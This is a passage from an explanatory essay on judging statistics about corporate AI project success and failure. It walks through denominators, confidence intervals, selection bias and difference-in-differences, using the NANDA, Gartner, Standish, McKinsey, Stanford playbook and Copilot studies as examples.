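Here C(52, i) is the number of ways to choose i organisations from 52. The solution, about 16%, is the upper limit. The lower limit, about 1.2%, is the rate at which three *or more* successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper–Pearson method. The table applies it to several counts that could have produced NANDA's percentages.

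| Assumed count | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 52 organisations interviewed | 3.8% | 0.5% to 13% |
| 3 of 52 organisations interviewed | 5.8% | 1.2% to 16% |
| 10 of 205 interviews and survey responses | 4.9% | 2% to 9% |
| 2 of 10 organisations with a pilot | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 organisations with a pilot | 30% | 7% to 65% |

If the interviews are the base, the failure rate per organisation could be from 84% to more than 99%. The success rate per pilot is far less certain, because only about ten organisations would have run a pilot. The 25% figure corrects the denominator by counting only those organisations, but it's too imprecise for a company to judge whether its own pilot is likely to work.

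Many textbooks teach a quicker formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the sample size. It works badly for small counts. For three successes in 52, it gives a range from −0.6% to 12%, though a success rate cannot be negative. When a study finds no cases, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. The "rule of three" is a better guide then, and puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. If a supplier shows a buyer 20 projects with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%.

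All these calculations assume a random sample, which NANDA did not have. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals suggest.

### The critics' case

Werbach called on NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. He guessed that the authors had done their best without understanding academic standards or how people would take their conclusions.

Wiblin is more suspicious of their motives. Two authors, an MIT professor and a postdoctoral researcher, were working on frameworks for AI agents. The others were a Microsoft product manager who works on agents and the founder of a start-up that develops them. Their report attributed the failures to AI tools that do not learn, remember or adapt to their context, recommended agent frameworks as the remedy and named NANDA as one of the best ways forward. It carried the MIT name but did not disclose these interests. Yet according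 to Wiblin, the main obstacle the survey identified was an unwillingness to adopt new tools, which better software might not solve.

Wiblin accepts that the authors probably believed in what they were building. Their interests are a good reason to check the figures, but the strongest objections don't depend on motive. The denominator is wrong for a claim about pilots, no matter who chose it. Journalists also added errors. Estrada's article described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, about two to three times the numbers in the report.

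The critics sometimes make similar mistakes. Wiblin suggests an alternative headline, that a quarter of custom AI applications quickly turn a profit. But the chart counts organisations, not applications, and an organisation could qualify through better productivity without any profit. He also says almost all *workers* at the surveyed companies use AI, when the finding was that staff at over 90% of *companies* used it.

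Raynovich, an industry analyst, argues that a 95% failure rate is impossible because his firm's database contains more than 130 companies reporting gains from AI. He admits that the database leans towards successes. The argument would fail even without that bias, because 5% of 3,000 companies is 150.

The NANDA study therefore provides little evidence in either direction. As Werbach says, a lack of proof that most deployments fail doesn't establish that they succeed. The pilots also ran on models from 2024, so even a perfect study of them would reveal little about the systems companies can buy in late 2026.

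### Gartner's five rates from one survey

Gartner surveyed 782 IT infrastructure managers in November and December 2025. This survey is larger and clearer about its units, but its results can still support headlines that appear to contradict each other.

| Rate | What it is a share of | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| 28% fully succeeded | AI uses | Most corporate AI falls short |
| 20% failed outright | AI uses | Four in five AI projects avoid failure |
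| 52% did neither | AI uses | Most AI projects have mixed results |
| 77% had at least one success | Managers | Three in four managers succeed with AI |
| 57% had at least one failure | Managers | Most managers have seen AI fail |

The 52% is what remains after subtracting the successes and failures from 100%. Anyone who counts it as failure gets a failure rate of 72%, more than three times Gartner's.

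The shares of managers add up to 134%, so at least 34% of managers must have had both a success and a failure, as one would expect from people who run several projects. If each project independently has a 28% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure, a manager with four projects has a 73% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.72⁴) and a 59% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.8⁴). Both figures are close to what Gartner found, although real projects in the same department are unlikely to be independent.

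If each manager ran ten projects, 96% would have at least one success and 89% at least one failure, even though the AI was no better or worse. A rise in the share of companies with "at least one successful AI project" may therefore mean only that companies are trying more projects.

### The claim that 80 to 85% of AI projects fail

The widespread claim that 85% of AI projects fail is older and has even less evidence to support it. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, a chapter in a book for practitioners, suggests that the claim probably comes from a February 2018 press release. In it, Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them.

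The figure was a prediction, made when only 4% of the chief information officers in Gartner's survey had implemented AI, so there were few projects to measure. It also referred to erroneous outcomes, which are different from failure. A fraud detector that wrongly blocks some honest customers produces erroneous outcomes, but a bank may still find it useful.

Later that year Gartner (2018) surveyed 307 digital commerce organisations, and about 70% of them considered their AI projects very or extremely successful. This figure is a share of organisations that were already using or piloting AI, and it is based on their own opinion of their projects. Someone who had misread the first press release would think that Gartner had contradicted itself within eight months.

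People who give the 80% version usually cite the research organisation RAND. RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) repeats that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for IT projects without AI. The researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. They did not estimate the failure rate themselves, and could not have done so from these interviews.

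Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* nevertheless presented the figure as a finding of RAND's research. It also compared AI projects with technology start-ups instead of IT projects, although start-ups fail for different reasons and at different rates.

### The CHAOS figures on software projects

Any claim that AI projects fail twice as often as ordinary IT projects needs a failure rate for ordinary projects. The best-known figures come from the Standish Group, a research firm whose CHAOS reports began in 1994. Standish called a project successful if it finished on time and on budget with all the features its planners had specified. A "challenged" project finished late, over budget and with fewer features.

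| Year | Successful | Challenged | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| 1996 | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| 1998 | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| 2000 | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| 2004 | 29% | 53% | 18% |

Standish's failure rate for 2004 was 18%, or 71% with challenged projects included. Doubling those rates gives 36% and an impossible 142%. The 80% figure for AI is twice Standish's failure rate only for 1996, when the rate was 40%. The software news site InfoQ reports that Standish held back that year's survey while it investigated why failures had risen as cost overruns fell.

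Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef of VU University Amsterdam examined a deeper problem with the definitions in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010). Standish compared each project's result with its initial forecast, so its success rate measures how projects turned out relative to their plans, without accounting for usefulness or user satisfaction. A system that cost €1 million to build would count as a success if its managers had budgeted €3 million, but as challenged if they had budgeted €950,000.

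Eveleens and Verhoef applied the definitions to 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 real projects. *The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures* (Eveleens, 2009), a set of slides on the same work, gives the results for three organisations.

| Projects | What they forecast | Typical error of the forecasts | Standish success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 867 | Cost | 233% | 67% |
| 140 | Cost | 12% | 59% |
| 121 | Duration | 21% | 5.8% |

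The organisation with the worst forecasts had the highest success rate. Its managers judged projects by whether they stayed within budget, so staff added large safety margins. The organisation with 140 projects forecast costs well, with errors in both directions, but this lowered its success rate. If forecasts are as likely to be too low as too high, about half of all projects will exceed them. Each further condition for success lowers the rate more. When Eveleens also required the promised features, this organisation's rate fell from 59% to 35%. The organisation with the 5.8% rate made consistently optimistic forecasts.

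This evidence shows that nobody can compare or average Standish's rates across organisations without knowing how each organisation makes its forecasts, though it doesn't show that software projects usually go well.

Gartner's 28% has a similar weakness, because Gartner counted a use as fully successful if it met expectations for its return. Many managers who had failures told Gartner they had expected too much too soon. If managers learn to expect less, the success rate will rise even if the technology doesn't improve. Gartner's press release of February 2018 advised companies that needed a financial target for an AI project to "set the target as low as possible". Following this advice may be sensible management, but it would make a company's success rate almost meaningless.

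### McKinsey's share with an effect on profit

Measuring profit avoids the problem of expectations but still requires a denominator. In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey published *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), in which 37% of respondents reported that AI had affected operating profit at all. Another Fortune article, Estrada's *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work gets done* (2026), reported this as 37% of companies rather than of respondents.

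The difference matters because the respondents were not representative of businesses in general. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the sample as 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's contribution to global GDP, which corrects the balance between countries but not between large and small firms.

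FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that 44% of respondents to the same survey said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise. The share was 54% at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue and about a third at smaller ones. Since small firms far outnumber large ones, the share of all firms would be close to a third even if every respondent answered correctly. The 37% could be too high for the same reason.

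The 37% share could also change depending on whether it includes respondents whose organisations don't use AI. Nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one part of their organisation. If that figure is taken as 88%, then 37% of all respondents would be 42% of those at organisations that use AI. If the 37% already excludes non-users, it would be only 33% of all respondents.

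McKinsey's threshold is also low, since any effect counts, and respondents decide how much of the profit to attribute to AI. Its stricter category, "high performers", covers those who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its impact as significant. On a looser measure, 80% of respondents reported better individual productivity. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) cites NANDA's report alongside an October 2025 Wharton report that found a positive return at 75% of enterprises. These surveys cover different people at different times, so the differences between NANDA's 5%, McKinsey's 37% and Wharton's 75% don't show whether returns are growing.

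### Recomputing a published rate

A reader can often recalculate a published success or failure rate in a few minutes. In this invented example, a supplier advertises that 90% of its AI pilots succeed.

1. Find the original source and copy its exact wording. Check whether its author counted cases, asked for opinions or made a forecast. The supplier's technical note explains that it counted pilots.
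2. Turn the percentage into a fraction, and check that both numbers are whole. The supplier had 18 successes among 20 *completed* pilots.
3. List the earlier stages and divide by each of them. The supplier had sold the system to 100 customers, of whom 40 had started a pilot. The success rate is 18% per customer, 45% per pilot started and 90% per pilot completed.
4. Keep unfinished and mixed results separate. Another 20 pilots are still running, so it would be wrong to describe the other 55% of started pilots as failures. Only two, or 5%, have failed so far.
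5. Recount under a stricter definition. The supplier called a pilot successful if the customer renewed the contract. Only six customers could show a saving, which is 15% of the pilots started.
6. Calculate a confidence interval from the counts. For 18 out of 20 it runs from 68% to 99%.
7. Choose the denominator that matches the decision. A buyer considering a pilot is in the position of the 40 customers who started one, and should ask the supplier what has happened to the 20 who have not finished.

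## Checking how cases entered the study

A study can use the right denominator and still mislead if researchers chose cases because of how they turned out. Collections of success stories openly select cases this way. They don't report a success rate, but managers read them to learn what makes AI projects succeed, and this selection limits what readers can learn from them.

The most detailed recent collection is the *Enterprise AI Playbook*, which Stanford's Digital Economy Lab published in April 2026. Its 51 deployments come from 41 organisations in seven countries. To qualify, a deployment had to meet four criteria:

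- It was live, part of real work and in consistent use.
- Teams had relied on it for at least three months.
- It had produced value that the organisation could quantify, such as higher productivity, more revenue or more satisfied customers.
- The organisation could extend it to other teams, places or business units.

Pereira and colleagues held at least one structured 60-minute interview per company with executives and project leaders. They also collected internal metrics, project plans and financial updates, and asked for evidence from systems, documents or named owners. Most of the data is still self-reported, and the evidence of value is uneven. For example, the 30% productivity gain for a construction company's procurement system is a projection over three to five years, and the tenfold return is "expected".

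The dates are unclear too. The methodology chapter puts the interviews between August 2025 and February 2026, but the chapter on AI agents puts the data collection a year earlier, from August 2024 to January 2025. The discrepancy matters because AI models improved a great deal in that year.

Pereira and colleagues acknowledge the selection and write that their findings describe what success looks like, not how common it is. But three of their conclusions depend on the failures they did not study.

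### "Never the AI model"

According to the playbook's foreword, similar projects had vastly different outcomes, and the difference "was never the AI model. It was always the organization." Pereira and colleagues repeat this claim on the playbook's web page. A company could take it as advice to pick any model and spend its money on training and process redesign.

The entry criteria could produce this finding even if weak models ruined many projects. Suppose 100 companies start similar projects, and 50 choose a model that is too weak for the task and fail. The other 50 choose a good enough model and succeed, the well-run companies within months and the badly run ones after years. A researcher who interviewed only the 50 successes would correctly report that the differences among them came from the organisation, but would miss that the model caused every failure.

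Political scientists call this problem selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome to be explained. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) shows how it can make a theory look better supported than it is. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth in the developing world often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over workers during the boom years, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

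Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (severe repression) and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Once she included slow-growing countries, the apparent relationship between repression and growth vanished. Repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Her test was simple and, as she says, could not prove the theory false. But it showed that slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones, which researchers could not have learned by studying only five success stories.

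According to Geddes, a sample of successes can explain only the differences among successes. Pereira and colleagues' sample is therefore better suited to explaining why a technology company launched an AI support system in six months while a large bank needed years than to showing what makes projects succeed. Every project whose development method they could identify had used an iterative approach, starting small and expanding, but failed projects may be just as iterative. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, illustrates the problem with a joke that all successful executives brush their teeth (Krakovsky 2004). One executive in the playbook, whose company also iterates, guessed that 90% of its pilots and tests fail.

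Disclaiming any wider relevance does not help much. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, argues that the bias should worry even researchers who don't care whether their findings generalise. In the invented example above, the researcher would still be wrong about why these 50 companies succeeded, because a good enough model was one of the reasons.

The playbook also contains evidence against "never". Pereira and colleagues asked interviewees about earlier failures and sorted the causes into six groups:

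| Cause of earlier failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The organisation was not ready | 35% |
| Nobody had recorded critical knowledge | 27% |
| Legal or compliance teams blocked the project | 18% |
| The technology broke or was immature | 16% |
| Wrong problem or unrealistic expectations | 14% |
| Lack of talent or sponsorship | 12% |

The shares add up to 122%, so some cases had several causes. Each share matches a whole number of cases out of 51, and the 16% for technology is eight cases. About 31 of the 51 had failed before, so technology probably played a part in around a quarter of those. The true share may be higher, because the symptoms listed under missing knowledge include generic or wrong answers from the model, which a stronger model might have avoided.

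The chapter on choosing a model also conflicts with the foreword. Pereira and colleagues rated the model a critical differentiator in 19% of deployments and moderately important in another 39%. The remaining 42% could have swapped one model for another, though presumably only for one that was good enough. Among deployments for advanced tasks, such as complex coding or compliance analysis, the model was critical in 35%.

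Some of the companies do offer a comparison with failure. A translation company's first attempt to use AI in recruiting failed, and its second succeeded after the chief executive took charge and the team fixed the hiring process. The comparison is useful because the company and the task stayed the same. But a second attempt usually has newer models, so better models may also have contributed to the success.

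### Companies that failed and tried again

Pereira and colleagues found that 61% of the successful projects followed at least one failure. They infer that the full cost of a successful deployment usually includes the cost of a failed attempt, and they recommend telling managers that most AI projects fail the first time.

The 61% is the share of successes that had failed before. A company whose project has just failed needs to know the share of failures that later succeed, which could be almost anything. These two groups of companies are invented:

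| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at the first attempt | 100 | 100 |
| Failed, then gave up | 600 | 25 |
| Failed, tried again and failed | 150 | 25 |
| Failed, tried again and succeeded | 150 | 150 |
| Successes that had failed before | 60% | 60% |
| First failures that led to a later success | 17% | 75% |

Someone who interviewed only successful companies could not tell group A from group B. But a company that has failed should nearly always try again if it is in group B, and think hard before spending more if it is in group A.

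The same gap weakens the playbook's advice about leadership. In every case Pereira and colleagues could trace, the executive who sponsored the failed attempt also sponsored the successful one, and they found no one who had suffered for a failed AI project. They recommend keeping the sponsor and tolerating failure. This may be good advice, but a company that kept its sponsor, tolerated the failure and then wasted another two years would not be in the sample. According to Krakovsky, Denrell first noticed this problem at a seminar on entrepreneurs who had started several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and talent for winning over sceptics, but Denrell thought people would need the same qualities to "fail spectacularly".

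It is also unclear what counted as an earlier failure. One chapter describes the 61% as organisations with a failed AI project before the current one. The appendix describes them as deployments that had a significant failure before producing value, and that failure could be a bad month in the same project.

Some of the 51 successes may also have failed since. The playbook requires three months of use, and a system can meet that requirement but be out of use within a year. Geddes gives a historical example of data that ended at a favorable point. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that inflation in Chile would come under control as competing groups learned that their struggle was futile. His data ended in 1961, after inflation had dropped from 33% to 5% and then risen to 10%. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned this.

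### Cutting human review

The playbook's most consequential comparison is between two levels of human review. In what Pereira and colleagues call the escalation model, the AI handles at least 80% of the work alone and people review only exceptions or a sample. In the approval model, a person approves every output before anyone acts on it. The median productivity gain was 71% with escalation and 30% with approval. A manager could easily conclude that requiring approval cuts the potential gain by more than half.

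Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, explains why such comparisons tend to make the riskier option look better. Risky practices produce more very good and very bad results. Companies with very bad results close or change course, so they drop out of the comparison, and business writers prefer to study successful companies. Among the survivors, a risky practice can appear to improve performance even if it makes no difference across all the companies that tried it.

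Escalation is probably the riskier design. When staff approve every output, they can catch mistakes, so even a mediocre AI system may be worth keeping. Under escalation, the system works mostly alone, and if it isn't good enough to do that, its errors will reach customers and the company will withdraw it.

Suppose escalation succeeds in 30% of attempts and approval in 90%. These rates are invented. The example also treats the playbook's medians as the gain from every success and counts a failure as no gain.

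| | Escalation | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Successes | 30 | 90 |
| Average gain among successes | 71% | 30% |
| Average gain among all attempts | 21% | 27% |

A study of only the successful cases would find that escalation more than doubles the gain, yet a company choosing between the designs would do better on average with approval. If approval succeeds in 90% of attempts, escalation has the higher average gain only when it succeeds in more than 38% (0.9 × 30 / 71). At a 60% success rate, escalation's average gain would be 43%, compared with 27% for approval. The playbook contains no success rate for either design, so we can't tell from it which is better on average.

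Counting a failure as zero is also generous. If each failure instead counted as a 10% productivity loss, the averages would be 14% for escalation and 26% for approval. Failures may well do more harm under escalation, because a wrong answer can go straight to a customer or patient and the employees who would have noticed the problem are no longer looking. A manager who removes the approval step faces the risks seen across all such attempts, including projects that never became case studies.

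Pereira and colleagues warn that part of the gap between escalation and approval may reflect the tasks, since companies tend to use escalation for high-volume tasks with recoverable errors and approval for regulated or high-stakes work. Their averages by function support this. The average gain with escalation was 90% in IT operations but only 50% in claims processing, while with approval it was 80% in field service and 66% in clinical documentation. They add that less oversight is not always better, and that doctors must review every AI-written note for legal reasons.

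Comparing the designs on the same task would deal with that problem, but the failures would still be missing. The comparison also depends on how the deployments are categorized. In another chapter, Pereira and colleagues sort the same deployments by level of automation. In the "high automation" group, AI does more than 80% of the work and people review only exceptions or final outputs. That sounds much like escalation, but the median gain there was 40%. The group with the 71% median contained only ten cases, all of them AI agents working without human intervention.

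A company can collect better evidence than this before removing an approval step. While staff still check everything, they can record how often they correct an output, how serious each error is and whether the system would have flagged that output as an exception. Serious errors in outputs the system would not have flagged would get through under escalation, where staff review only the exceptions.

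### How to learn from successes

Denrell once asked some "best practices" experts whether they had studied failures as well as successes. They said they had not, because they were interested in success. They were partly right, since a single success is enough to show that something is possible. In one playbook case, a supermarket chain with about two dozen stores let an AI system decide what to buy, when and from whom. The chain reported 40% less waste and 80% fewer empty shelves, which, if accurate, shows that AI purchasing can work without human approval.

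Success stories are also a good source of hypotheses. Geddes considers such studies ideal for working out how something comes about and for identifying plausible causes, but they cannot test the theories they suggest.

In *The Success Case Method*, the evaluator Robert Brinkerhoff describes a method he designed to study failures as well as success stories. Evaluators survey a programme's participants, use the answers to find those with the best and worst results, and then interview them. BetterEvaluation's *Success case method* explains that the aim is to learn how well a programme works when it works, not how it performs on average. NNLM (2014), a network of medical libraries, adds that evaluators should test rival explanations for what they find.

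Each story needs evidence that would "stand up in court". In one study, a financial adviser who ranked last in her region took a course in emotional intelligence. Eight months later she ranked second, and her assets under management had risen from less than $250,000 to more than $1.6 million. When a senior executive dismissed the story, Brinkerhoff listed everyone who would have to be lying for it to be false, including her manager, her colleagues and whoever kept the sales records. His list is a good answer to an accusation of fraud, but the records prove only that her sales rose. She and her manager could have been wrong that the course was responsible, even though they were certain of it.

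Evaluators often learn more from unsuccessful cases than from successful ones. A computer company built an expensive simulator to train technicians on a particular server, but many of them never used the training. Brinkerhoff compared the successful cases with the others and found that managers were sending technicians whose clients did not own the server. Interviewing only satisfied technicians would probably not have revealed this.

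The survey also makes it possible to calculate what share of participants succeeded. In another programme, 60% of participants had achieved something worthwhile, 12% had achieved less than the company hoped, and 28% had not used the programme's tools. A company could do the same with an AI assistant by surveying everyone who has access, then interviewing the ten people who gained most and the ten who gained least. The survey should include people who have left the company or lost access, since they are easy to forget and may have had the worst experience.

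One study of corporate AI covers both a success and a failure, and it gives some support to the playbook's emphasis on organisation. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) describes how three researchers followed software developers at a multinational fashion company for four years. They compared two projects by the same team: a tool for distributing products to shops, which succeeded, and a later one for improving the ratio of sales to payroll costs, which failed. The team's membership and experience therefore cannot explain the difference.

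The researchers point to the employees whose expertise the developers needed. For the distribution tool, these were about ten specialists who shared a boss, did much the same job and considered the tool's purpose central to their work. For the payroll tool, they were nearly 200 shop managers who had different bosses and local conditions and saw the tool's purpose as a side issue. This comparison can suggest why a project fails, which 51 successes cannot do on their own. But it covers only two projects, which the researchers picked because they seemed typical of success and failure, and the payroll tool may simply have had the harder technical problem.

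### How 306 survey responses became 86 deployed agents

Researchers can also select cases by outcome indirectly, through where they look. Geddes found that among East Asian countries alone, labour repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Scholars who specialised in the region had not chosen countries for their growth, but choosing the region had almost the same effect, because East Asian economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, against 1.0% in Africa.

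For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied how teams build AI agents that real people use, collecting data from April to November 2025. They recruited people through professional networks and events. For 20 in-depth interviews they used snowball sampling, starting with teams they knew at large technology companies and extending the sample step by step from there. Fifteen of the 20 cases came from mature or late-stage organisations, and all 20 agents were in production or a pilot. The researchers also surveyed 306 practitioners, reached through a Berkeley summit on agents, a meet-up, an online course and social media.

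Only three of the 20 interviewed teams had built their agent with an outside framework, a ready-made software kit for agents, compared with 61% of survey respondents with deployed agents. Pan and colleagues report that teams favour custom software for production agents, which fits the interviews but not the survey. Large technology companies have the engineers to write their own software, so differences in who was recruited may explain much of the gap.

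For their main survey results, Pan and colleagues kept only the 86 systems that were in production or a pilot. They left out the other 220, 195 of them probably because the stage was unknown and only about 25 because the system was not deployed. All the questions about the systems were optional, and only 111 people reported a stage. Pan and colleagues also report that 82% of those 111 systems were deployed, which would be 91 systems rather than 86.

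The 82% also does not show how often agents reach real users. Respondents who had worked on several systems had to choose one, and the instructions suggested the one they knew best or the most developed. An engineer with one live agent and four abandoned prototypes could report only the live agent as a success, and the four prototypes would be missing from the data.

To their credit, Pan and colleagues also publish the results for all responses, including prototypes, research projects and retired systems. People's reasons for building agents hardly change, and neither do their tolerance for slow responses and their use of frameworks. Other results do differ:

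- Agents in the full data can take more steps before they need human input. Among deployed agents, 68% stop within ten steps.
- They more often combine four or more AI models.
- Their developers rely more on automated methods to write the instructions and check the results, and less on people.
- Slightly fewer teams compared the agent with an alternative that was not an agent, 34% against 39% for deployed systems.

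These differences look small partly because the full data includes the deployed agents. The percentages in the last item are consistent with 16 of 47 teams overall and 12 of 31 teams with deployed agents, which would leave four of the other 16, or 25%. With so few teams, the gap could easily be due to chance.

Pan and colleagues interpret the lower autonomy of deployed agents as a deliberate choice to keep them reliable, and their interviews support this. But the survey recorded each system only once, so it can't show whether teams reduced an agent's autonomy before release or whether the more autonomous agents were never released. If many of those agents were never released, the playbook's high gains from escalation would come from an unusually successful minority. The survey can't provide the odds of release, because some systems in the full data were research projects that nobody intended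 to deploy.

Pan and colleagues fairly describe their results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Questions to ask of any collection of cases

A supplier's customer stories are the most selective collections of all. The supplier chooses the customers, needs their permission and usually writes the text. A reader can put the same questions to these stories as to an academic study:

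- What did a case need to get in? If measurable value was a condition of entry, the collection can't show that AI usually produces value.
- How many cases did the authors consider, and why did they reject the others? Fifty successes out of 60 candidates mean something different from 50 out of 5,000.
- Where did they look? Conferences, professional networks and a supplier's account managers all lead to people with something to show.
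- Who chose the system to describe, and who described it? An executive who sponsored a project, or a supplier who sold it, has reasons to remember it kindly.
- Did any failed projects share the supposed cause of success? If nobody checked, it is only a hypothesis.
- When did the authors stop watching? Find out whether the system is still in use, and whether the results have lasted.
- Would the conclusion survive if the missing cases had all failed? Try some invented odds, as in the example of human review, and see how bad they have to be before the advice changes.

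A buyer can go further and ask the supplier for a list of every customer who signed a contract in a single quarter at least a year ago. The buyer should choose the quarter, pick five names at random and phone them all, including any who have since cancelled.

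## Comparing with what would have happened without the AI

A customer chosen at random from a supplier's list can describe what changed after an AI system was introduced, but not how much of the change would have happened anyway. Evaluators usually estimate this by comparing the same staff before and after, comparing users with similar non-users, following groups that receive the system at different times, or randomly assigning who receives it.

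### Three estimates from one group of support agents

In late 2020 a large American software company began giving its customer-support agents an AI assistant, built on an early GPT model, that read their chats with customers and suggested replies. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom used the assistant during the study. Those agents resolved an average of 2.0 problems an hour before they received the assistant and 2.5 afterward. Agents who never received it averaged 1.7.

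Comparing users with non-users suggests that the assistant added 0.8 problems an hour, or 47%. Part of that is selection bias, because the users were already 0.3 ahead before they had the assistant. Matching can reduce this bias by pairing each user with a non-user who has the same experience, office and past results, or by making a similar adjustment statistically. But it accounts only for measured differences.

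A before-and-after comparison gives 0.5, or 25%. It compares users with their own earlier results, so their head start doesn't affect the estimate, but it assumes that nothing else would have changed. Agents get faster with experience, and customers' problems vary with the season. Managers may also introduce a tool after a bad quarter, when results would probably have recovered anyway.

Difference-in-differences uses both comparisons at once, by subtracting the change among non-users from the change among users:

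effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

The non-users' 1.7 is an average over the whole study. The table splits it into before and after figures, which were invented to reproduce the study's result.

| Problems resolved per hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who received the assistant | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Agents who never did | 1.6 (invented) | 1.8 (invented) | +0.2 |
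| Difference | 0.4 | 0.7 | **+0.3** |

The effect is 0.3 problems an hour, or 15% of the users' starting level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached their 15% with a fuller version of the same calculation:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the result of agent i in month t, αᵢ is that agent's usual level, δₜ is whatever affected all agents that month, and Xᵢₜ is the agent's time in the job. AIᵢₜ is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the effect of having it. εᵢₜ is the remaining variation.

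The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the AI. Evaluators can check whether the groups were changing at the same rate before the AI was introduced, but not whether they would have continued to. Here, managers chose which agents to train first. If they had favoured the agents who were improving fastest, the estimate would be too high. The managers said they aimed to keep enough agents on duty during training, which is fairly unlikely to have biased the estimate.

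A staggered introduction, in which people start at different times, can cause another error if the analysis uses early starters as the comparison group for late ones. Suppose that with an assistant, an agent resolves one more problem a day than without it in the first month, and three more than without it in the second. One group starts in January and another in February. From January to February, the late group's daily average rises by one and the early group's rises by two, so the estimated effect is 1 − 2 = −1, and a helpful assistant appears harmful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with several methods designed to avoid this error and got similar results.

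The 15% is also an average of very different effects. Newer and less skilled agents improved by about 30%, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, found that using the AI cut response times by about 12% in one of five groups of agents and raised them by about 9% in another. In the group that slowed down, customers were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes.

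### Danish workers' pay and hours

Difference-in-differences can also show that an apparent benefit of AI existed before people adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including journalists, teachers and software developers, in late 2024. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers were using the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, mainly ChatGPT.

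Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users whose employers did not. Users without that encouragement earned about 4% more. These gaps were just as large before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they don't show that AI skills raised pay. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes since that date and found almost no effect on pay or hours. They could rule out average effects above 2% after two years. They found no gain in pay even among daily users and people who reported saving more than an hour a day.

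Users' pay had already been rising slightly faster than non-users', so the trends were not quite parallel. The 2% limit adjusts for this by assuming the earlier trend would have continued. Without that adjustment, month-by-month estimates rule out only effects above 3%. The same method did find that users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, so it could detect changes where they existed.

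### Being offered Copilot and using it

Random assignment doesn't need parallel trends, because chance makes the groups alike on average. The largest workplace trial of this kind took place between September 2023 and October 2024. It tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams that ran on GPT-4-generation models. Sixty-six large firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave a randomly chosen half of them access for six months. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured the results from the software's activity logs, so it didn't rely on anyone's estimate of the time saved.

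Access to Copilot cut the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. This is the effect of offering the tool (the intention-to-treat effect), so it includes the 10% of workers who never opened it. For workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours a week.

Dillon and colleagues could not simply compare regular users with everyone else, because people decide for themselves how much to use a tool. They used a calculation that amounts to this division:

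effect of regular use = effect of the offer ÷ increase in the share of regular users caused by the offer

The two published effects imply that regular use was about 36 percentage points higher in the group offered Copilot than in the control group (1.3 / 3.6), where some workers obtained it anyway. The result applies to people who became regular users because of the offer. Someone who would have ignored the tool might have gained nothing from being made to use it.

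Dividing by the share of regular users assumes that the offer saved no time for anyone else, which is doubtful here. The median worker with access used Copilot in 39% of the weeks, too few to count as a regular user but enough to save some time. Suppose, using invented figures, that of every 100 workers with access, 36 were regular users who saved 3 hours a week, 54 were occasional users who saved 0.4 hours, and 10 never used it. Together they would save about 130 hours a week, or 1.3 per worker, as in the trial. Dividing 1.3 by 0.36 gives 3.6 hours, although the regular users saved only 3. The 1.3 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the assumption about other workers.

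### Reported minutes and observed work in the British civil service

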